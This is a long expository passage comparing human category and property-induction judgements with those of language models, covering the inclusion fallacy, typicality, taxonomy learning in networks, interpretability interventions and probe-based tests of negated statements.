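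Chater and colleagues also measured the effect of people changing their minds. In the second week of a version with only yes-or-no answers, one group judged the conjunctions while a control group judged the single categories again. The researchers then combined the control group's new answers by logic.

| | Overextended | Underextended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students judged the conjunctions | 12.0% | 3.1% |
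| Researchers combined the students' answers | 5.4% | 4.2% |

Changes of mind could therefore explain nearly half of the overextensions, but not the imbalance. The imbalance also remained when students could answer "just a tool" or "just a weapon", so they had not accepted the conjunction simply because they lacked a better option.

Averaging two prototypes, as in the geometric example of a "powered vehicle", can make an item fit the conjunction better than it fits either part. People rarely judge this way. In the first of these experiments, only 3 per cent of answers rated an item higher for the conjunction than for both of its parts. More often, clearly belonging to one category made up for narrowly missing the other. The order of the categories also mattered. Items that students rated +3 for one category and −2 for the other averaged +0.47 for the conjunction, a weak yes, when the higher-rated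 category came after "which is also", but −0.79 when it came first. "A tool which is also a weapon" and "a weapon which is also a tool" describe the same things, so on average the students accepted one description and rejected its equivalent. In the yes-or-no version, however, the effect of order was not statistically significant.

Chater and colleagues suggest that people relax their standards when they have more requirements to satisfy. A director who needs a tall, blond actor with a Scottish accent and a good memory may settle for sandy hair and average height. If so, there should be more overextension with three categories than with two, and an experiment with 36 students found this pattern.

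Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and colleagues (2018) give a very different explanation in *Modeling Human Decision-making*. They argue that many people have no answer until they are asked, and that the question helps to create it. They model such answers with the probability rules of quantum physics, but do not assume that the brain uses quantum processes. Under these rules, a conjunction can score higher than one of its parts. All three accounts can explain overextension, so observing it in people does not show which is right.

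People also judge categories joined by "or" inconsistently. Hampton found both overextension and underextension for categories such as "fruits or vegetables". Underextension here means that people rate an item as less a member of "fruits or vegetables" than of one of the two alone.

### The inclusion fallacy

The inclusion fallacy is the clearest conflict between similarity and logic in property induction. When people are told that robins have some unfamiliar property, they may find it more convincing that all birds have it than that ostriches do. But ostriches are birds, so the property can't be more likely to hold for all birds than for ostriches.

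Osherson and colleagues (1990) explained this with their similarity-coverage model. It adds up two things: how similar the premise categories are to the conclusion category, and how well they cover the smallest category that contains them all. Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, write the strength of an argument from premises P to a specific conclusion c as

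strength(P → c) = α × max sim(p, c) + (1 − α) × coverage(P, C)

where C is the covering category, α is a weight between 0 and 1, and "max" picks out the most similar premise. Coverage is the average similarity of the members of C to their nearest premise:

coverage(P, C) = (1/|C|) × Σᵢ max sim(p, cᵢ)

When the conclusion is about the whole of C, the strength is just the coverage.

Suppose there are only five kinds of bird, with these similarities to a robin:

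| Robin | Sparrow | Bluejay | Goose | Ostrich |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The coverage is 3.3 / 5 = 0.66, so the argument from robins to all birds has a strength of 0.66. With α at 0.5, the argument from robins to ostriches has a strength of

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.43

The model therefore rates the argument about all birds as stronger than the one about ostriches, even though anything true of all birds must be true of ostriches. The argument from robins to sparrows scores 0.78, so the model's ratings are logically consistent in that case.

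The choice of numbers hardly matters. The general argument beats the specific one by

α × (coverage − sim(robin, ostrich))

which is positive whenever ostriches are less similar to robins than the average bird is. Some members of a category must be below the average unless all of them are equally similar to the premise. Anyone who really judged arguments by this formula would therefore commit the fallacy about at least one member of almost any category.

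People also depart from logic when the premise is about the whole category. Sloman (1998) reported in *Categorical Inference Is Not a Tree* that people extend a property of birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even when they agree that both are birds. If every bird has the property, robins and penguins must both have it. People favor robins only because robins are more like the typical bird.

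The similarity-coverage model also predicts that an extra premise can weaken an argument, an effect called non-monotonicity. People find the argument "flies have the property, so bees have it" weaker when they also learn that orangutans have it. Adding orangutans widens the category to be covered from insects to animals, and flies and orangutans together cover animals poorly. If similarity and coverage are weighted equally, and the similarity of flies to bees stays at 0.7 while coverage falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the argument's strength falls from 0.7 to 0.55.

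Unlike the inclusion fallacy, this need not be a mistake. A property that flies and orangutans share is probably not special to insects, which removes one reason to expect it in bees. People may also assume that whoever chose the facts was trying to be helpful and mentioned orangutans for a reason.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same arguments

Simon Han and colleagues compared people with two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 792 pairs of arguments. The pairs covered eleven of the effects that Osherson and colleagues had described, with 24 pairs for each effect in each of three domains: mammals, birds and vehicles. They recruited 120 people and kept the 110 who passed at least three of four attention checks. Each person saw 66 pairs and said which argument in each was stronger.

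GPT-3.5 did poorly, and its answers often seemed to depend on the order of the arguments. The table shows where people and GPT-4 had a statistically significant preference in the direction the similarity-coverage model predicts.

| Predicted preference | People | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robin and bluejay → sparrow over robin and bluejay → goose | All three domains | All three domains |
| Robin → bird over penguin → bird | All three domains | All three domains |
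| Bluejay and falcon → bird over bluejay and falcon → animal | All three domains | All three domains |
| Robin → bird over robin → ostrich (inclusion fallacy) | Vehicles only | None, and the reverse for birds |
| Crow and peacock → bird over crow, peacock and rabbit → bird | All three domains | Mammals and birds |
| Fly → bee over fly and orangutan → bee | Birds and vehicles | None, and the reverse in all three |

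People clearly committed the inclusion fallacy for vehicles and showed no preference either way for birds. Their tendency to commit it for mammals fell just short of statistical significance. GPT-4 significantly preferred the logically stronger argument for birds. There was no domain in which both people and GPT-4 clearly committed the fallacy.

The comparison between "bird" and "animal" also tests the inclusion rule, and people got this right in every domain, so they had some grasp of inclusion despite their difficulty with vehicles. They followed the rule when the narrower conclusion was the closer match to the premises, but broke it when that conclusion was about something unlike the premises. This is good evidence that similarity influenced their answers. GPT-4's answers give no comparable evidence of the fallacy.

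GPT-4 differed most clearly from people, though without contradicting itself, on the flies and orangutans example. It chose the argument with the extra premise in all three domains, often explaining that more examples must make a conclusion stronger. Simon Han and colleagues suggest that it did not take into account how someone might have chosen the premises.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Each human result in the table rests on about 220 judgements, whereas GPT-4 saw each pair once and gave only 24, so a real tendency in GPT-4 could easily have failed to reach statistical significance. The researchers also tried four prompts and reported the one on which GPT-4 performed best, which may have made it look more human than it usually was. That prompt asked GPT-4 to write down its reasoning first, so the answers may not show its immediate judgements.

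In a second experiment, 610 people rated how likely single conclusions were, across 1,168 arguments. For conclusions about one kind of animal or vehicle, GPT-4's ratings matched people's nearly as well as the predictions of the similarity-coverage model did when that model used human similarity ratings. But GPT-4's ratings did not correlate with people's for arguments from a single premise to a conclusion about all mammals.

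The researchers then put GPT-4's similarity ratings into the formula to see whether GPT-4 was making good use of what it knew. For specific conclusions, the formula predicted people's answers better than GPT-4's direct answers did in three of six sets, and worse in two. GPT-4's knowledge of similarity was enough to imitate people fairly well, but this does not show that GPT-4 used that knowledge the way the formula does.

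### Typicality in newer models

If models judge membership by similarity, it matters whether the items that are typical for them are also typical for people. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) examined more than 40 models using 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, including the items from *Natural categories*. Because they studied the models' representations rather than their answers, they had to leave out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

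The researchers first clustered the items by the models' representations of them and compared the clusters with the human categories. They scored the match from 0, no better than chance, to 1, a perfect match. All the models beat chance, with an average score of about 0.55 using each model's best layer. Larger models did not always score higher. BERT-large, an early language model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as well as or better than models a hundred times larger.

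Models matched people much less well on typicality. For each item, Shani and colleagues took the cosine between the model's representations of the item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared the resulting ranking with human typicality ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that both put the items in the same order. BERT reached 0.38, but most models scored below 0.2. The layers that separated the categories best were generally worse at capturing typicality than the input layer.

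These weak correlations may be compatible with the evidence that language models reproduce human typicality ratings, because a model's answers may draw on more information about typicality than the cosine between two words captures. Simon Han and colleagues found a similar gap for similarity. GPT-4's similarity ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.6 for mammals, birds and vehicles, whereas cosines from an OpenAI model that converts text into vectors matched people's ratings relatively poorly. If models' answers to category questions follow human typicality, the weak correlations are evidence against models using only this cosine to answer them, but models could still use similarity in other ways.

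Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress information more than people do. They score a set of clusters by adding two costs:

cost = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits of information that an item's cluster gives about which item it is. Splitting eight items into two clusters of four, for example, has a complexity of one bit. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its cluster, so it is low when clusters are tight. The two are added to score a set of clusters, and a lower score is better. With complexity and distortion weighted equally (β = 1), the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories for every number of clusters tested.

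The researchers conclude that models favour statistical efficiency while human categories preserve richer meaning. But they found the models' clusters with a method that reduces the distortion term, which measures distances to the cluster centres. Nobody chose the human categories to minimize that term, so the clusters had a built-in advantage. The result is therefore weak evidence about how models or people form concepts. The finding on typicality doesn't have this problem.

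Models can also fail to use typicality where people do. *Hey, guess what* (2026) tested what people and models infer about events mentioned in conversation. Depending on the context, people inferred that some events were typical and others unusual. Only 6 of 28 model set-ups showed both kinds of inference, and four of those six were larger models that reasoned step by step. This is only indirect evidence about chairs and furniture, because events in a conversation are not members of a category.

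### Context and borderline cases

People's answers are least stable on borderline items, and there is some evidence that the same is true of models. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open models whether statements were true, false or neither, then asked again after giving the models 100 other statements to treat as true. Some of these were about fictional things, such as the city of Bikini Bottom, and others were about things the researchers had made up, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

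The models often stopped accepting true statements that they had accepted before. In the set about word definitions, the typical model stopped accepting 34 per cent of these after the fictional statements, and 49 or 67 per cent after the made-up ones, depending on how the researchers had generated the names.

Dies and colleagues looked for themes among the statements that models had dropped. In 12 of the 21 models, they found what they call borderline semantic relationships, such as "A violin is a string" and the link between canola and oil. This resembles the students' trouble with bookends, but the evidence is weak. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to propose themes by comparing dropped statements with similar ones that the models had kept, and they describe this analysis as exploratory. They counted the models in which each theme appeared, which does not show that borderline statements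 were more likely to be dropped than clear ones. Rare or obscure concepts appeared in more models, 15 of the 21. Some of the changes may also be reasonable, since they include switching to "neither true nor false", which is a defensible answer for "A violin is a string".

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested more directly whether context matters most in doubtful cases. They asked twelve models to choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine errand. According to the theory of human choice they were testing, people first recall similar purchases to decide which kind they face, then give more weight to quality for treats and to price for errands.

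Every model chose the expensive product more often when the purchase was a treat. In seven open models, the effect was largest for products that were neither clearly treats nor clearly everyday goods, and smaller for clear cases such as dish soap and watercolour paints. When the researchers showed the models eight other purchases before the question, the share of expensive choices was 49 per cent if all eight were errands and 74 per cent if all eight were treats.

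A threshold alone can make a prompt change borderline choices more than clear ones. Suppose a prompt always adds the same amount to a model's score for the expensive product, enough to raise the chance of choosing it from 50 to 73 per cent. The same addition would raise a 95 per cent chance only to 98 per cent. The model would look more sensitive in borderline cases, even though the prompt changed its score by the same amount in every case.

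Sun and colleagues have a better test, because they also compared the scores before applying any threshold. The prompts changed these scores more when the model had been uncertain without a prompt, which a constant shift cannot explain. This fits the idea that context helps a model categorize doubtful cases, although Sun and colleagues note that other theories may predict it too.

The models' choices moved in the human direction, but usually not for the reason the theory gives. According to the theory, seeing a purchase as a treat should make a buyer both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Across ten models and five kinds of prompt, only 26 per cent of model-prompt combinations showed both changes. Another 12 per cent showed the opposite of both, and the remaining 62 per cent showed one without the other.

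### Why matching answers do not settle the mechanism

People and models give the same answers to many easy comparisons. Both rate sparrows as more likely than geese to share a robin's properties, and both rate robins as better evidence than penguins about birds in general. But someone who knew biology and did not use similarity directly would often give the same answers, because similar species do share more properties. The informative cases are those where similarity and logic give different answers, such as robins and ostriches. In those cases, GPT-4 showed no clear sign of the mistake people make.

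Even if a language model made the same mistakes as people, the cause would still be unclear. Overextension in people has at least three competing explanations, so a model that overextended conjunctions at the same rate could be averaging prototypes, using a looser standard for membership or doing something else. A model might also answer that car seats are not furniture because people treated them that way in the text it learned from, without comparing a car seat with anything.

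*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) takes a more favourable view of the similarity between people and models. It compared the answers of 142 people and 46 models to everyday causal reasoning questions and found similar patterns of error. One model's accuracy across question types had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy. The paper's subtitle attributes the similarity to "shared mechanisms". A match that close across many types of question is less likely to be a coincidence than a match on one question, but agreement within each type was only moderate. Questions that are hard for any reasoner would also produce some of the match.

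Differences are stronger evidence than likenesses, but they aren't conclusive either. Sun and colleagues infer from the failure on price and quality that models and people decide by different mechanisms. Their inference depends on the theory being right about people, since they didn't run the same questions on human subjects. Two systems can also use the same method and still disagree. Hampton's reply about quarters and pizzas gives one reason, which is that two systems can measure similarity the same way but apply different thresholds. The similarities themselves can also differ, and the work of Shani and colleagues suggests that models' representations order items differently than people do.

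None of these comparisons gave models Hampton's triples about car seats, chairs and furniture. Testing models on them would show whether a model contradicts itself on the same items as the students did, but not whether similarity was responsible. To find that out, researchers would need to change how similar a model's representations of two items are, while altering its other knowledge as little as possible, and see whether its answers change. This is possible with an open model, though not with a student.

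## The view that models learn category hierarchies and mix similarity in

Another explanation of the contradictions is that models learn from text that car seats are chairs and that chairs are furniture, and use this taxonomy when they answer. On this view, similarity also influences the answers, and contradictions appear where it conflicts with the taxonomy.

In a simple version of this view, a model that knows all birds have some property scores another thing for the same property by

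score = w × membership + (1 − w) × similarity

where membership is 1 for a bird and 0 for anything else. Let w be 0.5 and the threshold 0.6. A sparrow with a similarity of 0.9 to birds scores 0.95, and a bat with a similarity of 0.8 scores only 0.4. But a very odd bird with a similarity of 0.1 scores 0.55, so the model denies it a property that it accepts for all birds. Only birds with a similarity below 0.2 cause this contradiction, and with w at 0.6 or more none would.

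The mixed view predicts that both category membership and similarity matter. A model that used similarity alone would treat two equally similar things the same way, even if only one of them was a bird. Penguins would inherit the properties of birds as reliably as robins do if the model used only the taxonomy.

### Why a network learns broad categories first

A network that learns facts about individual items can develop a taxonomy without being given one. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019) worked out why this happens in a very simple network. Its input picks out an item, such as a canary, and its output gives a score for each property, such as flying. One hidden layer between them holds the item's representation. Each step only multiplies by a table of weights, and training adjusts the weights slightly after each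 example to reduce the error.

The table below slightly extends their example.

| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits such a table into independent patterns. Each pattern links a group of items, or a contrast between items, to the properties that go with it. The strength of a pattern is called its singular value. Here the strength is √7 (about 2.65) for the pattern that all four items share, √3 (about 1.73) for the contrast between animals and plants, and 1 each for the contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose.

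The network learns each pattern separately. For a pattern of strength s, this takes a time of about

t = (τ / s) × ln(s / ε)

where τ sets the pace of learning and ε is the small strength from which every pattern starts. With ε at 0.01, the network learns what all four items share after 2.1 units of τ, the difference between animals and plants after 3.0, and the differences within each pair after 4.6. Saxe and colleagues showed that when items inherit their properties down a branching tree, broader distinctions have greater strengths, so the network learns them first.

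*Précis of Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2007) explains the same effect in words. Early in training, the network represents all animals almost identically, so whatever it learns about one spreads to the others. Learning that a canary moves helps it learn that a salmon moves, but learning that a canary sings also pushes it towards predicting that a salmon sings, and later examples reverse that change. Changes for shared properties therefore accumulate, while changes for properties of individual animals tend to cancel out.

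This order of learning produces temporary errors. When the network in the example separates animals from plants but not canaries from salmon, it gives both animals a score of 0.5 for flying. The salmon gets 0.25 from the pattern that all items share and 0.25 from the animal pattern, and the contrast with the canary subtracts 0.5 only later. Saxe and colleagues found that the salmon's score for flying rose and fell in the same way in their network, although the training data contained no flying salmon. A network without a hidden layer learns all the patterns at nearly the same speed and never makes this kind of error.

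The hidden layer also explains why items that share a deeper category end up closer together. Each pattern the network has learned adds one coordinate to an item's representation:

coordinate of item i on pattern α = √aα × vᵢα

where aα is the strength the network has learned so far and vᵢα is the item's place in the contrast, positive for animals and negative for plants, for example. Canary and salmon are on the same side of every contrast except their own. When the network has learned to separate animals from plants, canary and salmon still have a cosine of 1, while canary and oak have a cosine of 0.21. At the end of training, these are 0.37 and 0.14.

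If we then teach the network that a canary has some new property, changing only the weights that lead to that property, the network extends it to item j with a score of

hⱼ · hᵢ / |hᵢ|²

where hᵢ is the canary's representation and hⱼ is the other item's. In the example, this gives 0.37 for the salmon and 0.14 for the oak. The network has no separate store of categories, so its taxonomy consists entirely of which representations are close to which.

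The network can therefore learn the tree perfectly and still break the inclusion rule. A corresponding formula scores new items that have a familiar property, based on how close the properties' representations are. Suppose we tell the trained network only that a "blick" flies. For the table above, the formula gives the blick 1 for flying, 0.65 for moving and 0.51 for growing. But everything in the table grows, and everything that flies also moves. With a threshold of 0.7, the network classifies the blick as flying but not moving, so it has learned that the two go together without learning that flying implies moving.

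Language models are much more complicated than this network, and Saxe and colleagues note that a linear model cannot capture many aspects of semantic knowledge, such as computations that depend on context. But networks can learn such structure without a table of facts. *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences* reports that three kinds of network learned complex semantic relationships among 720 words from about five million words of speech to children.

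### A made-up taxonomy in real language models

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether language models develop the kind of structure the theory predicts. They took partly trained models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo 2, and continued their ordinary training for 10,000 steps. During the first 5,000 steps, they replaced four of the 32 text sequences in each batch with sentences about the invented entities. These sentences made up about 2 to 4 per cent of the text.

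The eight entities were the leaves of a binary tree, and each branching point had two properties shared by all the entities below it. Siblings therefore shared six properties, entities related one level further up shared four, and the rest shared two. The training text contained no category names or statements that two entities were alike. One entity also had a test property, which the training text never attributed to its sibling. Each of the other six entities had its own control property.

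The researchers then measured how much more probable the model found the test property than the control properties for the sibling, E. They called this the induction advantage:

induction advantage = average over prompts of [ log p(test property | E) − (1/6) × Σᵢ log p(control propertyᵢ | E) ]

If a model gave the test property a probability of 2 per cent and each control property 0.5 per cent, the advantage would be the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. An advantage of zero would mean the model had no preference for the property of E's closest relative. To make the comparison fair, the properties differed only in their last word, and the competing words had the same number of tokens (the pieces a model splits text into). Ten of the twelve prompt wordings had not appeared in training.

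Pythia with 160 million parameters and OLMo 2 with a billion both extended the test property to the sibling more strongly than they extended the control properties. Their confidence was highest for facts stated in the text. In a second version, the researchers left out the shared properties, so nothing in the text showed which entities belonged together, and this difference disappeared. This is good evidence that the pattern of shared properties caused the models to generalize along the tree, since the invented words carried no other information about it.

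As the theory predicts, the representations changed so that pairs of entities sharing a deeper category had higher cosines. Sobotka and colleagues then joined the closest entities into pairs, the pairs into fours, and the fours into one tree. This recovered the true tree exactly for the billion-parameter OLMo 2 and almost exactly for the 160-million-parameter Pythia, but failed for both models before they saw the sentences. The method always produces a balanced tree, so the shape itself is not a finding. However, eight entities can be arranged in such a tree in 315 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck. Each published tree comes from only one of the three vocabularies the researchers tried.

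Models that had gone through more ordinary training before the invented entities were introduced generally showed a larger induction advantage. The advantage fell with model size across Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 models with one and seven billion, when all of them were given the same sentences. The researchers suggest that a large model can memorize each fact quickly and so has less need to group entities by what they share. In support of this, larger Pythia models memorized the facts faster and generalized along the tree more slowly.

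This doesn't show that larger models are worse at taxonomies in general. In practice, developers give larger models more training data, and Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may need more exposure before they form categories. Each model also kept the learning rate from its original training, so size was not the only difference. A smaller advantage also doesn't mean more contradictions, since siblings don't have to share every property.

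In another experiment, models learned one taxonomy and then a second that put the same names into different groups. They gradually lost the old grouping and learned the new one less well than models that had never seen the old one. Sobotka and colleagues think that the entities kept traces of their earlier categories. If so, a model whose training text groups things in several ways may hold more than one taxonomy and use different ones for different questions, though the experiment did not test this.

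The prompt can also change which grouping a model uses. The researchers taught billion-parameter versions of Pythia and OLMo 2 only the shared properties, then introduced the test property in the prompt. After some repetition, the models extended it to the entity's sibling. When the prompt listed properties that implied a different grouping, the models at first followed the taxonomy from training, but with enough repetition they extended the property to the entity closest according to the prompt. This flexibility is useful when a user wants to correct a model, but it also means that a model could use different groupings to answer two related questions in different conversations.

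Once the models were no longer trained on the invented sentences, they lost both the facts and the generalization within a few hundred steps.

### Pairs that separate membership from similarity

In Sobotka and colleagues' tree, closer relatives always share more properties, so category membership and similarity lead to the same answer. With real categories, they can lead to different answers. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra used real categories to test four open models with two to nine billion parameters. They told each model that one category was "daxable", an invented word, and asked whether another category was daxable too. They compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No".

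The researchers paired 44 broad categories with 2,016 members and 2,016 non-members, for 4,032 pairs in total. Half of the non-members were the things most similar to the category and half were the least similar. They chose these non-members once with a similarity measure based on how words are used in text, and once with a measure based on which of three objects people picked as the odd one out. The second measure represents each category by the average of its members, which works as a prototype.

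These are the answers that the larger Gemma 2 model gave after learning that garden tools are daxable.

| Is it daxable? | Garden tool? | Similarity to garden tools | Probability of "Yes" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shovel | Yes | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Hose | Yes | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Spear | No | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Ham | No | 0.13 | 0.01 |

These scores show the influence of both category and similarity. The hose scores higher than the spear although it is less similar to garden tools, which fits a model that has learned that hoses are garden tools. But the hose also scores lower than the shovel, and the spear scores much higher than the ham.

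Across all pairs, the models favoured "Yes" for members and "No" for non-members in 79 to 90 per cent of cases, a measure that Rodriguez and colleagues call taxonomic sensitivity. Replacing "daxable" with another invented property in half of the pairs made almost no difference. When the question was about a different property from the one in the premise, the models favoured "No" in 83 to 98 per cent of cases, so they were not just favouring "Yes" for any two similar nouns.

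The probability of "Yes" also rose with similarity. The correlation was between 0.59 and 0.68 for the similarity measure based on people's choices, and between 0.26 and 0.42 for the one based on text. These correlations overstate the effect of similarity, because members are usually more similar to a category than non-members are, so even a model that used only the taxonomy would show some correlation. Average scores also rose with similarity among members and among non-members, which is better evidence that similarity itself has an effect. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, similarity explains many of the models' errors, both when they denied the property to members and when they granted it to non-members.

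An error can be a contradiction only if the model denies the property to a member, such as a hose, while taking the premise to cover all garden tools and agreeing that a hose is one. Rodriguez and colleagues took category membership from reference lists instead of asking the models, so their results don't show how many of the errors were contradictions.

Similarity alone might also explain the apparent effect of the taxonomy. The comparison of the hose with the spear shows only that something besides the researchers' measure of similarity affects the answer. Gemma's own representation of "hose" might be closer to "garden tool" than its representation of "spear" is, which could be enough to produce both answers. Rodriguez and colleagues chose not to use the models' own similarities, partly because each model would then have needed different pairs. Their results therefore rule out a model that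 relies solely on either of the two measures, but not one that relies solely on its own similarities.

Swapping the two categories gives some support to this rival view. An inheritance rule passes properties from birds to robins but not the other way round. When the researchers reversed pairs of this kind, the models changed from "Yes" to "No" in only 24 to 49 per cent of cases. Similarity would explain why they often didn't change, since it is usually the same in both directions. But inferring a property of birds from robins is also a reasonable guess, as in any property induction. The result also depends on wording, since a different prompt raised the smallest model's figure from 24 to 55 per cent.

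### Swapping part of a representation

Rodriguez and colleagues changed the models' representations to find out what the models use to answer. Their method, distributed alignment search, tests whether a network works like a simple program with a named step. The program here checks whether B is a kind of A and whether the two properties match, and answers "Yes" if both are true.

Suppose a model correctly answers no when asked whether orchids share a property of birds, and yes when asked whether robins do. If part of its representation holds the result of checking whether one thing is a kind of another, copying that part from the robin question into the orchid question should change the answer to yes, even though the text still contains the word "orchids".

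The difficulty is finding the right part, because one result may be spread over many numbers. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that should say yes only if two inputs are both 1. The network turns the pair of inputs through 20 degrees, adds the two resulting numbers and says yes if the sum is above 1.8:

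| Inputs | First number | Second number | Sum | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | No |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | Yes |

If we copy only the first number from the bottom row into the top row, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the answer is still no, although changing the first input from 0 to 1 should make it yes. The first input affects both numbers, so copying one transfers only part of that input's effect. If we first rotate the numbers back by 20 degrees, each number represents one input. We can then copy the first number, rotate the result forward again and get the correct answer.

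Distributed alignment search learns the right rotation from examples. Training adjusts only the rotation, not the network's weights, so that copying some of the rotated coordinates has the effect the program predicts. The version that Rodriguez and colleagues used, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates to copy. Researchers then test the rotation on new pairs of questions and count how often the network gives the predicted answer.

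At the best positions in the four models, copying had the predicted effect in 80 to 90 per cent of cases. These positions included the last piece of the second category's name, in layers roughly 10 to 20 of the larger Gemma. A search this flexible might produce effects that are only weak evidence about the model. Geiger and colleagues found that it could partly control even a large network with random weights. As a check, Rodriguez and colleagues tried to make the models answer with the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" instead of "Yes" and "No", which worked less well.

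They then tried the same rotations only on pairs where membership and similarity conflict, such as hoses and spears. The table gives the results for the similarity measure based on people's choices.

| Model | Correct answers with nothing copied | Copying worked, all kinds of pair | Copying worked, conflicting pairs only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
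| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

With the text-based measure, the fall was smaller, from 0.86–0.90 to 0.81–0.85. In another test, the researchers trained the rotation only on similar members and dissimilar non-members, so it could succeed by finding either taxonomy or similarity. This rotation also did substantially worse on conflicting pairs. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are entangled, meaning that the same part of the representation carries both.

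This conclusion is plausible, but the fall in the table could have a simpler cause. Copying counts as successful only when the final answer matches the true taxonomy, and the success rates for all kinds of pair are almost the same as the models' ordinary accuracy. Models make more mistakes on conflicting pairs even without copying, so some of the fall may come from those mistakes, wherever in the model they arise.

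Even a perfect result would not show what the copied part contains. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a part of the representation that behaved in every test as though it held the relation between the two words. But it split almost perfectly into one piece that identified the first word and another that identified the second. BERT had combined the two words but had not yet computed their relation. The parts that Rodriguez and colleagues found might also hold two nouns that have not yet been compared.

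### Storing a taxonomy and using it

The recovered trees show that a model's representations contain a taxonomy, but not that the model uses it to answer questions. In Sobotka and colleagues' experiments, the tree and the generalization appeared after the same training and depended on the same shared properties. This is consistent with the model using the tree to answer, but the researchers did not move one entity's representation to another branch to see whether its inferred properties changed.

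*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) compared language models with versions that had also been trained on images. The image-trained versions did better on questions that required taxonomic knowledge, such as those where a broader word had replaced a specific one. But when the researchers asked directly about category membership for 276 pairs of categories, the image training had not generally changed the models' judgements. The models seem to have improved at applying a taxonomy they already had. Contradictory answers about car seats could likewise come from a failure to apply a sound taxonomy rather than from similarity.

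Results from small models may not carry over to leading models, which are far larger and often reason in writing before answering. A perfectly regular tree of eight invented entities also lacks much of what makes real categories difficult, including exceptions and overlapping groups. Sobotka and colleagues expect that a larger or messier taxonomy would weaken the effect without reversing it, but they have not tested this. Rodriguez and colleagues used real categories, but only of concrete objects.

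The mixed view also doesn't specify how much weight similarity should get, and whether contradictions occur depends on that weight. In the formula at the start of this section, raising w from 0.5 to 0.6 removes them. Similarity could then still lower an unusual bird's score, but not below the threshold. To test whether the view explains contradictions, researchers would need to ask each model about the premise, the membership and the conclusion, then check whether the inconsistent answers are concentrated on dissimilar members. Even if they were, the view would not explain contradictions that involve no categories, such as Qwen3.8-27B's rejection of both a statement and its negation.

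## Whether one settled judgement lies behind a model's answers

A model that rejects both a statement and its negation may still represent which of them is true. On what we can call the misreading view, it does, but the readout, which turns the representation into an answer, loses that judgement. On the patchwork view, the model has no single judgement, because each wording of a question sets off its own computation and nothing makes the results agree. A better readout can help remove the contradictions only if the representation contains a correct judgement.

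Researchers usually test the misreading view with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recover information from a model's representations. If a probe correctly classifies a statement as true or false but the model answers incorrectly, the error seems to arise when the model turns its representations into an answer.

### Negated statements

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with answers in six open-weight base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and in the assistants developers made from them. A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant and usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations.

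One set of questions consisted of 748 pairs of negated statements about geography. For example, "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true, because Bokaro is in India. Each statement's score was the log-odds of the model answering "True" and not "False". Laubrock measured how well the scores separated true statements from false ones with d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of sensitivity from psychology:

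d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

AUC is the share of true-false pairings in which the true statement scores higher, and z converts that share into standard deviations on a normal curve. An AUC of 50 per cent gives a d′ of 0, 76 per cent gives 1 and 92 per cent gives 2. An AUC of 24 per cent gives −1, which means that false statements tend to score higher than true ones. With 748 pairs, the maximum d′ is 4.54.

The threshold does not affect d′. Suppose a model gives every true statement a 30 per cent chance of being true and every false one a 10 per cent chance. With a threshold of one half, it rejects them all, yet d′ is at its maximum because every true statement gets a higher probability than every false one.

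| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
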